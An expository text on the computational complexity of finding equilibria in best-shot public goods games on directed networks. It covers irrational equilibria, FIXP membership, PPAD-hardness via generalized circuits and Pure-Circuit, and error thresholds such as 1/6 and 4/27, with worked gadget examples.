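Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) use this rule on directed networks in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*. Each player's best response varies continuously with the others' contributions, so a pure equilibrium always exists by Brouwer's theorem. Papadimitriou and Peng add that every equilibrium is pure if each further unit is worth less than the last, because a player who randomizes could do better by always contributing its average amount.

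We can embed any such game in a best-shot game by replacing each player i with a gadget of three players, v_i, a_i and b_i, and each arc from i to j with an arc from v_i to a_j. In every equilibrium of the new network, the exponents of the v players satisfy the equation above, so they form a pure equilibrium of the original game, and every pure equilibrium of that game arises in this way. For example, a game with 20 players who can contribute any amount becomes a best-shot game with 60 players who can only buy or abstain. Papadimitriou and Peng also proved, by a separate argument, that finding a sufficiently accurate equilibrium of the divisible game is PPAD-hard.

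The same equation also appears outside public goods games. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos describe networks of banks in which each bank owes one unit of money and its only income is insurance payouts on other banks' unpaid debts. If bank j fails to pay a share x_j of its debt, bank i receives the sum of x_j over the banks it has insurance on, and it fails to pay whatever part of its own debt this doesn't cover.

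### Nine players with no rational equilibrium

In the divisible game on a one-way ring of three, each player contributes half of e*. Embedding this game gives a best-shot network with nine players and 12 arcs. It consists of three gadgets, with extra arcs from v_1 to a_2, from v_2 to a_3 and from v_3 to a_1. Writing y_1, y_2 and y_3 for the exponents of the three v players, the gadgets require that

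- y_1 = max(1 − y_3, 0)
- y_2 = max(1 − y_1, 0)
- y_3 = max(1 − y_2, 0)

None of the three exponents can exceed 1, so we can leave out the max. The first two equations then give y_2 = 1 − (1 − y_3) = y_3, and the third becomes y_3 = 1 − y_3. So all three are 1/2, and each v player buys with probability 1 − √p. Since the v players randomize, all the a and b players must have exponent 1. The network has no other equilibrium.

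With p = 1/2, it is easy to check the players of the first gadget directly, and the other two gadgets are the same:

| Player | Can borrow from | Buys with probability | Chance that no predecessor buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_1 | b_1 | 1 − 1/√2, about 0.293 | 1/2 |
| a_1 | v_1 and v_3 | 1/2 | 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2 |
| b_1 | a_1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every player faces a chance of 1/2, equal to the price, so everyone is indifferent between buying and not buying. Because √2 is irrational, this equilibrium can't be written exactly as a list of fractions.

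Do Dinh and Hollender ended their 2024 paper by asking whether finding an exact equilibrium of the best-shot game is complete for FIXP, a complexity class for exact fixed points, or whether the game always has a rational equilibrium. The nine-player network answers the second question by showing that a rational equilibrium need not exist.

Whether the equilibrium in this example is irrational depends on the price. At p = 1/4, the v players buy with probability 1 − √(1/4) = 1/2, so the equilibrium is rational. To get an irrational equilibrium at this price, we can add a second ring of three gadgets and let each a player in it borrow from v_1 as well. Since v_1 has exponent 1/2, each v player in the second ring has exponent max(1/2 − y, 0), where y is the exponent of the v player before it. The same calculation gives all three an exponent of 1/4, so at this price they buy with probability 1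 − (1/4)^(1/4), which is again 1 − 1/√2.

If the *a* players in a third ring borrow from one player with exponent 1/2 and one with exponent 1/4, that ring has exponents of 1/8, and so on. Repeatedly taking square roots of a rational number between 0 and 1 eventually gives an irrational number. So for every rational price there is a network with no rational equilibrium.

According to *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020), Nash pointed out that a three-player game can have only irrational equilibria, whereas a two-player game with rational payoffs always has a rational one. In general games, the payoffs can be chosen to produce such equilibria, but in the best-shot game only the price and the network can be chosen.

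### Is the exact problem FIXP-complete?

Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, introduced FIXP to classify problems whose solutions may be irrational. A search problem is in FIXP if it amounts to finding a fixed point of a function that a circuit can compute from the inputs and rational constants by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Finding an equilibrium of the best-shot game is in FIXP because the equilibria are the fixed points of the map that sends each s_i to s_i + (q_i − p), cut off at 0 and 1, which can be computed with these operations.

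Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an equilibrium is FIXP-complete for games with three or more players. They also proved that if the circuits that define FIXP may multiply only by constants, the class equals PPAD. In the best-shot game, working with exponents turns products into sums, which is consistent with finding exact exponents being in PPAD.

The nine-player network removes one obstacle to the best-shot game being FIXP-complete, but doesn't show that it is. If every network had a rational equilibrium, the game could not express the irrational solutions of other problems in FIXP. Completeness would require it to express all such solutions, including ones much more complicated than 1 − √p.

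It can't, at least under Etessami and Yannakakis's definition. Their translations turn an instance of one problem into an instance of another. They then recover each number in a solution of the first by multiplying a single number in a solution of the second by a rational number and adding a rational number. Every best-shot network with a rational price p has an equilibrium in which every probability is 0, 1 or 1 − p^y with y rational. These numbers can be written with roots, and they still can after that multiplication and addition.

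In *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, Orzech and Rinard (2025) constructed a four-player game with payoffs of 0, 1 or 2 whose only equilibrium cannot be written using rational numbers, the four basic operations and roots. One player's probability in it is about 0.529, a solution of a degree-six equation that no such formula can express. Finding an equilibrium of this game is a problem in FIXP, but no translation of the kind just described can turn it into a best-shot game. The exact best-shot problem is therefore not FIXP-complete under those translations.

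This argument leaves open whether a more flexible translation could work, such as one that computes each number from several of the network's probabilities. A second reason to doubt it concerns how hard it is to get near an equilibrium. In a general three-player game, an approximate equilibrium need not be near an exact one. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that even when no player can gain more than an extremely small amount by switching, some probability can differ by almost 1 from its value in the only equilibrium.

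They also showed that getting near an exact equilibrium would let us solve the square-root sum problem, which asks whether a sum such as √5 + √11 + √23 is at most a given whole number. We can settle this example with a calculator, but with many terms the sum might be so close to the whole number that a computer would need an enormous number of digits to tell which is larger. Etessami and Yannakakis wrote in 2010 that whether this problem is even in NP had been a major open question since the 1970s.

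In the best-shot game, getting near an exact equilibrium is no harder than finding the exponents. These are short enough to write down, and a computer can check them quickly and then calculate 1 − p^y to as many digits as needed. If a translation turned three-player games into best-shot games and preserved nearness, the exponents would serve as short, checkable evidence for the answer to any instance of the square-root sum problem. So proving that the best-shot game is FIXP-complete under such translations would also show that the square-root sum problem is in NP, which is a much older open question.

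Do Dinh and Hollender's question appears to have no published answer. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos returned to the same game in October 2026, but they studied how closely a fast algorithm can approximate an equilibrium.

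## Why is even a rough mixed equilibrium hard to compute?

Every directed network has a mixed equilibrium, and a close approximation would be enough for most purposes. But Papadimitriou and Peng proved in 2021 that, for some constant ε > 0 that doesn't depend on the network's size, finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium of the directed best-shot game is PPAD-hard. So unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm, no fast algorithm can reach that accuracy on every network.

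The proof translates End-of-Line into a circuit with loops, the circuit into a game about sums, and that game into a best-shot game. Papadimitriou and Peng took the first translation from earlier work and contributed the other two.

### Circuits with loops

In an ordinary circuit, values enter at one end and pass through the gates in order, so the circuit is easy to evaluate. A generalized circuit may contain loops, so a gate's output can affect its own input. The task is to find values for all the wires that satisfy every gate at once.

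The smallest example is a NOT gate whose output is also its input. No value works if the wire can carry only 0 or 1, but if it can carry any number x from 0 to 1 and the gate outputs 1 − x, then x = 1/2 works. In general, if the gates compute a function f and a loop feeds the output back as the input, the solutions are the points where f(x) = x. Brouwer's theorem guarantees such a point when f is continuous.

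Chen, Deng and Teng introduced these circuits for their proof about two-player games. The gates can set a constant, copy, add, subtract, multiply by a constant, compare two numbers, and compute AND, OR and NOT. In the approximate version of the problem, each gate's output may be off by up to ε. With ε = 0.1, any x between 0.45 and 0.55 satisfies the looped gate above.

The comparison gate has to give the right answer when its two inputs differ by more than ε, but it may output anything when they are closer. It needs this extra leeway because a gate that jumped from 0 to 1 at an exact point wouldn't be continuous, and a circuit containing it might have no solution.

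### Why a constant error matters

Daskalakis and colleagues in effect showed that generalized circuits are hard to solve when the allowed error is exponentially small in the circuit's size, n. Chen, Deng and Teng proved the same for errors that shrink as a fixed power of 1/n. Neither result rules out a fast algorithm that achieves an error of 1% on circuits of every size. Rubinstein (2014) proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that the problem stays PPAD-hard at some constant error.

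The difficulty has to come from a large number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has about a million points, and a computer can try them all. In 60 dimensions, the same grid has about 10^120 points. Rubinstein therefore used a function in many dimensions, based on 1989 work by Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis. The function encodes an End-of-Line network so that any point it moves by less than some constant reveals the end of a line.

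A circuit that computes this function must first work out which small cube the input point lies in. Near a boundary between cubes, the comparison gates can give wrong answers. Chen, Deng and Teng dealt with this by averaging over many nearby points, most of which are safely away from any boundary, but the points had to be so close together that the method tolerated only tiny errors. Rubinstein's function moves points near two or more boundaries in nearly the same way whichever cube they are in, so the averaging only has to handle points near a single boundary. A constant number of sample points is enough for this, and they can be far enough apart to tolerate a constant error.

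*Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Solution Concepts for Generalized Circuits* (Schuldenzucker and Seuken, 2019) describes three problems with a later step of Rubinstein's proof, which converts any circuit into one where each value feeds at most two gates. The problems arise because the logic gates must output the correct bit only when their inputs are within ε of 0 or 1. Raising ε applies this requirement to more inputs, so a solution can become invalid when the allowed error grows. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos credit the 2019 paper with repairing the hardness results that depended on this step. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) also proved constant-error hardness by a different route, so the result that the best-shot proof starts from still holds.

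### From products to sums

The gates of a generalized circuit add and subtract, but a player in the best-shot game reacts to a product, the chance q_i that none of its predecessors buys. Papadimitriou and Peng connect the two through the threshold game, in which a player's number x_i must be 1 if its predecessors' numbers sum to less than a threshold t and 0 if they sum to more. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, a player may choose freely if the sum is within ε of t. Otherwise its number must be within ε of the required value.

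To turn a threshold game into a best-shot game, we keep the network and set the price to p = e^(−t). For t = 1/2, the price is about 0.607. Given an equilibrium of the best-shot game, we recover the numbers as

x_i = −ln(1 − s_i), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

Taking logarithms turns the product q_i into a sum. With t = 1/2, x_i is half the exponent y_i, except where it is cut off at 1.

The translation magnifies errors slightly. Suppose t = 1/2 and ε = 0.01. In a well-supported equilibrium, a player may do anything when q_i is between 0.597 and 0.617. Taking logarithms turns this range into sums from about 0.484 to 0.517, so the error grows from 0.01 to about 0.017. Papadimitriou and Peng prove that it grows by at most a factor of 8 when ε is small enough. For very small errors the factor is close to 1/p, which is below 3 at all the prices they use. Any constant factor would suffice, because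 a constant error divided by a constant is still a constant.

The same argument also works at other prices if we define x_i as half of the exponent at the price we choose. The factor changes, but it gets large only when the price is close to 0 or 1.

### Arithmetic with households

The remaining step is to build a threshold game that behaves like a given circuit. Papadimitriou and Peng use the three-player gadget, whose output player has exponent max(1 − x, 0) when the inputs' exponents sum to x. In the threshold game with t = 1/2, all the numbers are halved, so the output is max(1/2 − x, 0) when the inputs sum to x. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, the output may be off by ε, because the gadget's first player can take any value when the sum it faces is within ε of 1/2.

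Every arithmetic gate is a combination of such gadgets:

| Gate | Construction | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | one gadget without inputs | 1/2 | ε |
| copy x | a gadget with input x, then one with that output | min(x, 1/2) | 2ε |
| add x and y | a gadget with inputs x and y, then one with that output | min(x + y, 1/2) | 2ε |
| subtract y from x | a gadget with input x, then one with that output and y | max(x − y, 0) | 2ε |
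| halve x | four gadgets, with the result fed back | x/2 | 5ε |

For subtraction, the first gadget gives 1/2 − x and the second gives 1/2 − y − (1/2 − x), which is x − y.

Halving a value x requires a loop that feeds the result, z, back in as an input. The first gadget turns x into 1/2 − x. The second takes 1/2 − x and z as inputs and outputs x − z. The third and fourth together copy x − z, and this copy is z. So z = x − z, and therefore z = x/2.

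Suppose we want to subtract 0.06 from 0.3 and halve the result. This takes six gadgets, or 18 players. At the price of 0.607, a player with the number x buys with probability 1 − e^(−x), so the input player with 0.3 buys with probability 0.259. The gadgets' output players behave like this:

| Gadget | Inputs | Output | Chance of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtract, first | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.181 |
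| subtract, second | 0.20 and 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.213 |
| halve, first | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.229 |
| halve, second | 0.26 and the final 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.113 |
| halve, third | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.316 |
| halve, fourth | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.113 |

We can check the last gadget in the original game. Its first player can borrow from the third halving gadget's output player and from its own gadget's output player. The chance that neither buys is 0.684 × 0.887, or about 0.607, which equals the price, so the first player is willing to randomize, as the gadget requires.

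### Keeping errors from piling up

The arithmetic gates represent "true" as 1/2 and "false" as 0. The gadget turns 0 into 1/2 and 1/2 into 0, as a NOT gate should, but it also passes on any error in its input and may add another ε. With ε = 0.01, a chain of 25 such gates can be off by 0.25, which is halfway between true and false. The proof's circuits contain long chains of logic gates, which get longer as the End-of-Line problem grows. Using these gates would therefore prove hardness only for errors that shrink as the number of players grows.

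Arithmetic gates don't have this problem, because the definition of a generalized circuit only requires their output to be approximately correct for the input they actually receive. If a copy gate receives 0.27, it has to output roughly 0.27, even if it should have received 0.3. A logic gate has to meet a stricter requirement, because whenever its inputs are within ε of 0 or 1, its output must also be within ε of the correct bit. A gate that adds to its input's error breaks this requirement, however small ε is.

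Papadimitriou and Peng solve the problem by using 0 and 1 as the logic gates' values. A single player with one predecessor is then a NOT gate. With ε = 0.01, if the predecessor's number is below 0.49, the player's own number must be at least 0.99, and if the predecessor's is above 0.51, the player's must be at most 0.01. The gate therefore reduces an input error of 0.4 to at most 0.01. This doesn't work if "true" is 1/2, because a player whose only predecessor is at exactly 1/2 faces a sum equal to the threshold, so any number is allowed for that player.

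An OR gate takes two more players, arranged like players A and B in the NP-completeness proof. The first borrows from both inputs, so it abstains if either is true. The second borrows from the first and does the opposite. Combining OR and NOT gates then gives AND gates.

The circuit's other gates still use 0 and 1/2, so values must be converted in both directions. To convert x from 0 or 1/2 to 0 or 1, a gadget first computes 1/2 − x. A new player then borrows from the gadget's output player and from a player fixed at 1/4, which gives a sum of 3/4 − x. If x is 1/2, the sum is 1/4 and the new player's number is 1. If x is 0, the sum is 3/4 and its number is 0. Small errors in x don't change the result, because both sums are far from the threshold. A copy gate is enough for the other direction, because it never outputs more than 1/2.

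In the 2023 journal version, Papadimitriou and Peng shorten the proof by using a result from a 2021 study of first-price auctions by Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and others. The result shows that solving generalized circuits to within some constant error is PPAD-complete even if the only gates are addition capped at 1/2 and max(1/2 − x − y, 0). The gadget computes the second operation, and two gadgets in a row compute the first, so the proof needs no separate logic gates.

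The cap also lets these two operations correct errors in a bit's value. Suppose "false" arrives as 0.05 instead of 0. Adding it to a copy of itself gives 0.1, the gadget turns that into 0.4, doubling 0.4 gives 0.5 because of the cap, and the gadget turns 0.5 into 0. If "true" arrives as 0.45 instead of 0.5, the same four steps give 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The incoming error disappears, and only the small errors from the four steps remain.

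Neither version of the proof gives a value for ε. It depends on the constant in Rubinstein's theorem, which Deligkas and colleagues describe as extremely small. As of 2021, no known result ruled out a fast algorithm with an error of, say, 0.001, which might have been good enough in practice.

### Hardness of the divisible game

In the divisible game, players can contribute any amount. A pure equilibrium always exists, and a player's best response is max(1 − x, 0), where x is the total its predecessors contribute. Papadimitriou and Peng proved that finding a pure equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even if each contribution only has to be within ε of the best response, where ε shrinks like some fixed power of 1/n.

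The proof is a reduction from two-player win-lose games, in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Finding approximate equilibria of these games was already known to be PPAD-hard at such small errors. The reduction builds a divisible game with one contributor for each action of either player. Contributor i benefits from contributor j if the two represent actions of the same player, or if action i loses against action j.

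Matching pennies is a small example. Each of two players shows heads or tails, and the row player wins if the coins match, while the column player wins if they differ. The network has four contributors:

| Contributor | Benefits from |
|---|---|
| row-heads | row-tails, column-tails |
| row-tails | row-heads, column-heads |
| column-heads | column-tails, row-heads |
| column-tails | column-heads, row-tails |

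In the only equilibrium, all four contribute 1/3, so each has a total of 1 including its own contribution. To get each player's strategy, we divide each of that player's two contributions by their sum. This gives heads and tails with probability 1/2 each, which is the equilibrium of matching pennies.

An action's total measures how often it loses. In equilibrium, nobody's total is below 1, because anyone with a smaller total would give more. Anyone who contributes has a total of exactly 1, because with a larger total they would give less. The totals of a player's actions all include the same amount from that player's own side, so the actions in use are those that lose least often against the other player's mix, which makes them best responses.

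The division would fail if one side contributed nothing. Papadimitriou and Peng rule this out by assuming that, whatever one player does, the other has an action that wins. They can assume this because a game in which some action left the other player no way to win would have an obvious pure equilibrium. If each player has n actions, each side then contributes at least about 1/(4n) of the total. Errors grow in proportion to n when we pass from contributions to a single symmetric game, and again when we split that game into two strategies. This is one reason the result needs a precision that improves with n.

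In the journal version, Papadimitriou and Peng ask whether win-lose games are hard at a constant error too. They probably aren't. Rubinstein points out that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta have an algorithm for two-player games at any constant error that takes only slightly more than polynomial time. If the problem were PPAD-hard, every problem in PPAD would have an algorithm nearly that fast.

But a shorter argument, which doesn't involve win-lose games, shows that the divisible game is hard at a constant error. A contributor whose two predecessors contribute x and y contributes max(1 − x − y, 0), which is the three-player gadget's operation on a scale twice as large. One contributor can therefore replace the gadget, and two in a row can perform addition. These two gates are enough for hardness at some constant error, by the result that the journal version takes from Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos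 and others. Papadimitriou and Peng don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from what they use.

The difficulty of finding an equilibrium depends on how contributions combine. If a player benefits only from the largest contribution it has access to, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and Papadimitriou and Peng adapt the proof for the best-shot game to show that finding a mixed one is PPAD-hard. If only the smallest contribution counts, nobody contributing is an equilibrium.

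### Is the problem in PPAD?

Papadimitriou and Peng describe the best-shot problem as PPAD-complete, but in their theorem they state only that it is PPAD-hard. Membership in PPAD isn't automatic for games with many players. Rubinstein notes that if payoffs can be any function that a computer can evaluate quickly, finding a well-supported equilibrium is probably not in PPAD. Even estimating an expected payoff may then require random sampling.

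In the best-shot game, the expected payoffs come from a simple product, and Brouwer's theorem gives a direct proof that the problem is in PPAD. The proof uses the map that sends each s_i to s_i + (q_i − p), cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the map moves no probability by more than δ at some point. Then a player with q_i above p + δ must have s_i at least 1 − δ, or the map would move it further, and a player with q_i below p − δ must have s_i at most δ. We then round every probability within δ of 0 or 1 to that value. Each rounding changes another player's q_i by at most δ, so with n players the result is an nδ-well-supported equilibrium. For 60 players and ε = 0.01, δ has to be about 0.00017. Finding a point that the map barely moves is in PPAD even at much finer precision, so finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium is too.

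Other results agree with this. Daskalakis and colleagues had already shown that finding approximate equilibria is in PPAD when each player's payoff depends on a bounded number of others. This covers the hard networks built from the gadget, where no player needs more than three predecessors. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues' theorem about threshold games covers even exact equilibria, written as exponents. For the divisible game, membership in PPAD follows from Etessami and Yannakakis's result about circuits that multiply only by constants, since a contributor's best response uses only addition, subtraction and a maximum.

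Papadimitriou and Peng also translate the best-shot game into the threshold game, with the error growing by a factor of at most −4p ln p, or about 1.2 at p = 0.6. The translation as written has a small gap, because it treats a player who should abstain as having the number 0, while in an approximate equilibrium of the threshold game that number can be anything up to ε. If the number is above 0, the player sometimes buys, which is not allowed in a well-supported equilibrium. Starting from an exact equilibrium of the threshold game avoids the problem.

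### Other benefit functions

The hardness theorem for mixed equilibria covers only the best-shot game. Papadimitriou and Peng conjecture that it extends to every benefit function except the flat, steep and alternating ones. They had fast algorithms for finding pure equilibria in those three cases. They repeat the conjecture in the 2023 version and mention "several interesting challenges" in proving it.

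Hardness is easy to confirm when the benefit has a ceiling and both the first unit and the last useful unit are worth more than the price. For example, suppose the first three units of a good are worth 1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the price is 0.1. As in the proof for pure equilibria, we add two players without predecessors, who always buy and lend to everyone else. For the other players, one more unit is then worth 0.2 and any further units are worth nothing. This is the best-shot game with a relative price of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

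At a price of 0.6 this trick fails, because after two units nobody wants a third. With one extra player instead of two, the advantage of buying for everybody else is

0.7 × (chance that no other predecessor buys) + 0.2 × (chance that exactly one does) − 0.6.

The chance that exactly one predecessor buys isn't a product of one factor per predecessor, so taking logarithms no longer turns it into a sum. A proof for this good would need different gadgets, or a different way to encode numbers as probabilities.

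The exception for alternating benefits is also limited, because its fast algorithm finds only pure equilibria. The algorithm solves linear equations and finds a pure equilibrium if there is one. The one-way ring of three has none, and the equations don't give the mixed equilibrium that must exist. The algorithm therefore doesn't settle how hard it is to find a mixed equilibrium in large networks of this kind.

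Nobody appears to have published a proof of the full conjecture. In 2024, Do Dinh and Hollender strengthened the hardness result, but only for the best-shot game. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos's 2026 algorithms for goods that players buy or don't buy also work only for that game.

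## How much error must be allowed before the problem becomes easy?

On directed networks, finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium is trivial once ε reaches the smaller of p and 1 − p, and PPAD-hard at every constant below that. At p = 0.6, for example, the problem is trivial with an error of 0.4 but still hard with an error of 0.39. The looser ε-Nash equilibria are easier to find. At p = 1/2, a fast algorithm achieves an error of about 0.146 on every network, but nobody knows the exact error below which the problem becomes hard.

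### Circuits with a third value

Papadimitriou and Peng's 2021 proof works only for some unspecified and extremely small error. Explicit constants came from a problem that has no error term at all. In 2022, Deligkas and colleagues introduced Pure-Circuit and proved it PPAD-complete. It is about circuits with loops, where each node takes the value 0, 1 or "undetermined". Two kinds of gate are enough:

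- A NOR gate has two inputs and one output. If both inputs are 0, the output must be 1. If at least one input is 1, the output must be 0. In all other cases the output may be anything.
- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must copy it. If the input is undetermined, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

Every node is the output of exactly one gate, and the task is to find values that satisfy all the gates. If there were only NOR gates, making every node undetermined would be a solution, but PURIFY gates rule this out. Feeding their outputs into further PURIFY gates also gives any number of copies of a value, of which at most one is undetermined.

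A circuit with one PURIFY gate, with input u and outputs v and w, and one NOR gate, with inputs v and w and output u, has two solutions. If u were 0, v and w would also be 0, and the NOR gate would require u to be 1. If u were 1, v and w would also be 1, and u would have to be 0. So u is undetermined, and the PURIFY gate requires at least one of v and w to be 0 or 1. Neither can be 1, since u would then be 0, and they can't both be 0, since u would then be 1. One of them is therefore 0 and the other is undetermined.

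A solution always exists. Let each node carry a number from 0 to 1, let NOR compute 1 − max(x, y), and let PURIFY compute the two outputs max(2x − 1, 0) and min(2x, 1). These functions are continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem some assignment of numbers satisfies all of them at once. Reading every number strictly between 0 and 1 as "undetermined" then gives a solution. For instance, PURIFY turns 0.4 into 0, which is a definite value, and 0.8, which is undetermined.

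### Thresholds at one sixth

Deligkas and colleagues used Pure-Circuit to prove that threshold games, which Papadimitriou and Peng's proof uses as an intermediate step, are PPAD-hard at every constant error below 1/6. They also showed that 1/6 is the exact limit. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a short algorithm that solves the games at error 1/6. It assigns 5/6 to players with no predecessors and 1/6 to players with two or more. A player with one predecessor gets 5/6 if the predecessor has 1/6, and 1/6 if the predecessor has 5/6. The remaining players, whose single predecessors lead back to a ring, all get 1/3.

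With a threshold of 1/2 and an error of 1/6, a player's number must be at least 5/6 if its predecessors' numbers sum to less than 1/3, and at most 1/6 if they sum to more than 2/3. No number is below 1/6, so the numbers of two or more predecessors always sum to at least 1/3, and a player with that many predecessors is never required to have a number of at least 5/6.

Papadimitriou and Peng's translation from threshold games to the best-shot game reduces the error by a factor of 8. Since threshold games are hard for errors below 1/6, the best-shot game is hard for errors below 1/48, or about 0.021. This was the first explicit bound, but it was far below the errors at which the problem becomes trivial.

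In October 2026, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos found that generalized circuits have the same threshold. Solving them is PPAD-complete at every constant error below 1/6 and takes polynomial time at 1/6 or above. Previously, the problem was known to be hard only below 1/10, and the only known algorithm set every value to 1/2, which works only if an error of 1/2 is allowed.

The 1/6 comes from building a PURIFY gate out of twelve gates of a generalized circuit. At the tightest point, a comparison gate compares two numbers that would differ by 1 if every gate were exact. Errors in earlier gates can shrink the difference to 1 − 5ε. The comparison is reliable only if the difference exceeds ε, so ε must be less than 1/6.

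The algorithm for an error of 1/6 uses only the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. Every node starts at 1/3, and the algorithm updates each gate's output as its inputs change. Two inputs of at most 1/3 each have a sum between 1/3 and 2/3, so an addition gate can output 1/2 and be within 1/6 of the correct sum. Comparison gates are harder because new inputs could reverse the answer. The algorithm keeps the first answer that each comparison gate's inputs force, and Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos prove that later changes to the inputs never force the opposite answer. No value changes more than three times, so the algorithm soon stops.

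### Two gadgets

Do Dinh and Hollender got past 1/6 by translating Pure-Circuit directly into the best-shot game. In a well-supported equilibrium of that game, a player with a clear enough preference must follow it with certainty. This avoids the errors that arise in a threshold game, where a player who should have the number 0 may have anything up to ε, and several such errors can add up.

Finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every price p and every constant ε below both p and 1 − p. The problem becomes trivial once ε reaches either bound, because the advantage of buying, q_i − p, always lies between −p and 1 − p. If ε is at least p, it is an equilibrium for everybody to buy, since buying is never more than p worse than not buying. If ε is at least 1 − p, it is an equilibrium for nobody to buy, since buying is never more than 1 − p better.

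In the proof, each node of the circuit becomes a player. A player who always buys represents 1, one who never buys represents 0, and one who randomizes represents "undetermined".

A NOR gate needs only two arcs, one from each input player to the output player. If neither input player ever buys, the output player has nobody to borrow from. Its advantage from buying is 1 − p, which is above ε, so it must buy. If at least one input player is certain to buy, the output player's advantage from buying is −p, which is below −ε, so it must abstain. In all other cases, any output is allowed.

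A PURIFY gate with input u and outputs v and w uses 2l + 2 extra players, where l depends on p and ε. The players c_1, c_2, ..., c_(2l+1) form a chain in which u lends to c_1, each c lends to the next, and c_(2l+1) lends to w. The remaining player, d, can borrow from u and from the even-numbered players c_2, c_4, ..., c_(2l). Player d lends only to v, and v can borrow only from d.

Suppose first that u surely buys or surely abstains. Every player in the chain does the opposite of the one before, so the even-numbered players and w all do the same as u. All of d's predecessors therefore do the same as u, and d does the opposite. Player v does the opposite of d, so v does the same as u.

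Now suppose that u randomizes. At least one of v and w must then have a definite value. If w does, the gate is satisfied. If w randomizes, its advantage from buying lies between −ε and ε, so its only predecessor abstains with a probability between p − ε and p + ε. Both limits are strictly between 0 and 1, so this predecessor randomizes too. The same reasoning applies one step further back, and so on to u. Player u and the l even-numbered players therefore each abstain with probability at most p + ε, and

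q_d ≤ (p + ε)^(l+1).

In Do Dinh and Hollender's construction, l is the smallest whole number for which (p + ε)^l ≤ p − ε. This makes q_d less than p − ε, so d must abstain. Player v then has nobody to borrow from and must buy, which gives v a definite value.

With p = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, for example, l is 2. If w randomizes, d has three predecessors who each abstain with probability at most 0.6. The chance that none of them buys is at most 0.216, well below the 0.4 at which d would have a choice. The gadget grows quickly as ε approaches 1/2:

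| ε | l | Extra players per PURIFY gate | Predecessors of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 22 | 46 | 23 |
| 0.49 | 459 | 920 | 460 |

For any fixed ε, the size of the gadget is constant, so a computer can write the whole network down quickly.

The circuit with one PURIFY gate and one NOR gate becomes a network of nine players at ε = 0.1. Besides the gadget's arcs, v and w both lend to u. In one exact equilibrium, u, d and v each buy with probability 1/2, while c_1, c_3 and c_5 always buy and c_2, c_4 and w never do. The three players who randomize form a one-way ring in which u lends to d, d to v and v to u. This equilibrium gives w = 0 and leaves u and v undetermined, which is one of the circuit's two solutions. The network can't produce the other solution, where v is 0 and w is undetermined, because v must buy whenever u and w both randomize.

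### When players have few predecessors

Player d needs more and more predecessors as ε approaches the trivial bound. This led Do Dinh and Hollender to ask whether, at p = 1/2, the problem stays hard for every ε below 1/2 when each player's number of connections is capped at a fixed limit, or whether better algorithms are possible on such networks.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos showed that better algorithms are possible. They obtain one from any fast algorithm for generalized circuits with an error below 1/2, but the elimination procedure for pure equilibria is enough. We first settle the players whose choices are forced. Each remaining player has at least one remaining predecessor and no predecessor who surely buys. If nobody has more than k predecessors and every remaining player abstains with the same probability a, then q_i is between a^k and a for each of them. Choosing a so that these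 limits are equally far from p means solving

a + a^k = 2p,

and the error is a − p. With p = 1/2 and k = 2, a is about 0.618 and the error is about 0.118. When k = 1, the error is zero.

The gadget of Do Dinh and Hollender shows that no fast algorithm can do better for k ≥ 2, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. Their proof only requires that (p + ε)^(l+1) < p − ε, and l can be as small as 1. Let l + 1 = k, so that d has k predecessors, and suppose ε < a − p. Then p + ε < a, so (p + ε)^k < a^k = 2p − a < p − ε. The gadget therefore works, and no player in the network has more than k predecessors.

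Neither paper combines these two results, but together they show that the threshold is exactly a − p for networks where players have at most k predecessors. (The number a may be irrational, but rounding it can add as little error as we like.) Limiting how many others each player lends to wouldn't make the problem easier, because Pure-Circuit stays PPAD-complete when each node is an input to only one gate, and in the resulting networks nobody lends to more than two others.

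### Occasional mistakes

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player may take the worse action as long as it does so rarely, because its expected loss is the probability of taking that action times the difference between the two payoffs. This tolerance makes approximation much easier.

Suppose everybody buys with probability 1 − p, whatever the network looks like. If buying is better for a player, it still abstains with probability p and loses at most 1 − p when it does. Its expected loss is therefore at most p(1 − p). If abstaining is better, the player still buys with probability 1 − p and loses at most p when it does, which gives the same bound. The error is at most 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.24 at p = 0.6, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 for the trivial well-supported equilibria.

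We can do better by settling the forced players first. Let every remaining player abstain with probability a. Each has at least one remaining predecessor, so q_i is at most a. If the player would do better to buy, its expected loss is at most a(a − p). If it would do better to abstain, its loss is at most (1 − a)p. These limits are equal when a² = p, so every remaining player should buy with probability 1 − √p, which corresponds to an exponent of 1/2. The error is then

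p(1 − √p).

At p = 1/2, each of these players buys with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, and the error is about 0.146. A player with a single remaining predecessor, who should always buy, can lose this much, and so can a player with so many predecessors remaining that it should never buy. The error is largest at p = 4/9, where it is 4/27, or about 0.148, so this method guarantees an error of at most 4/27 at every price. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos prove the same bound with a version of their circuit algorithm, which amounts to elimination in this game.

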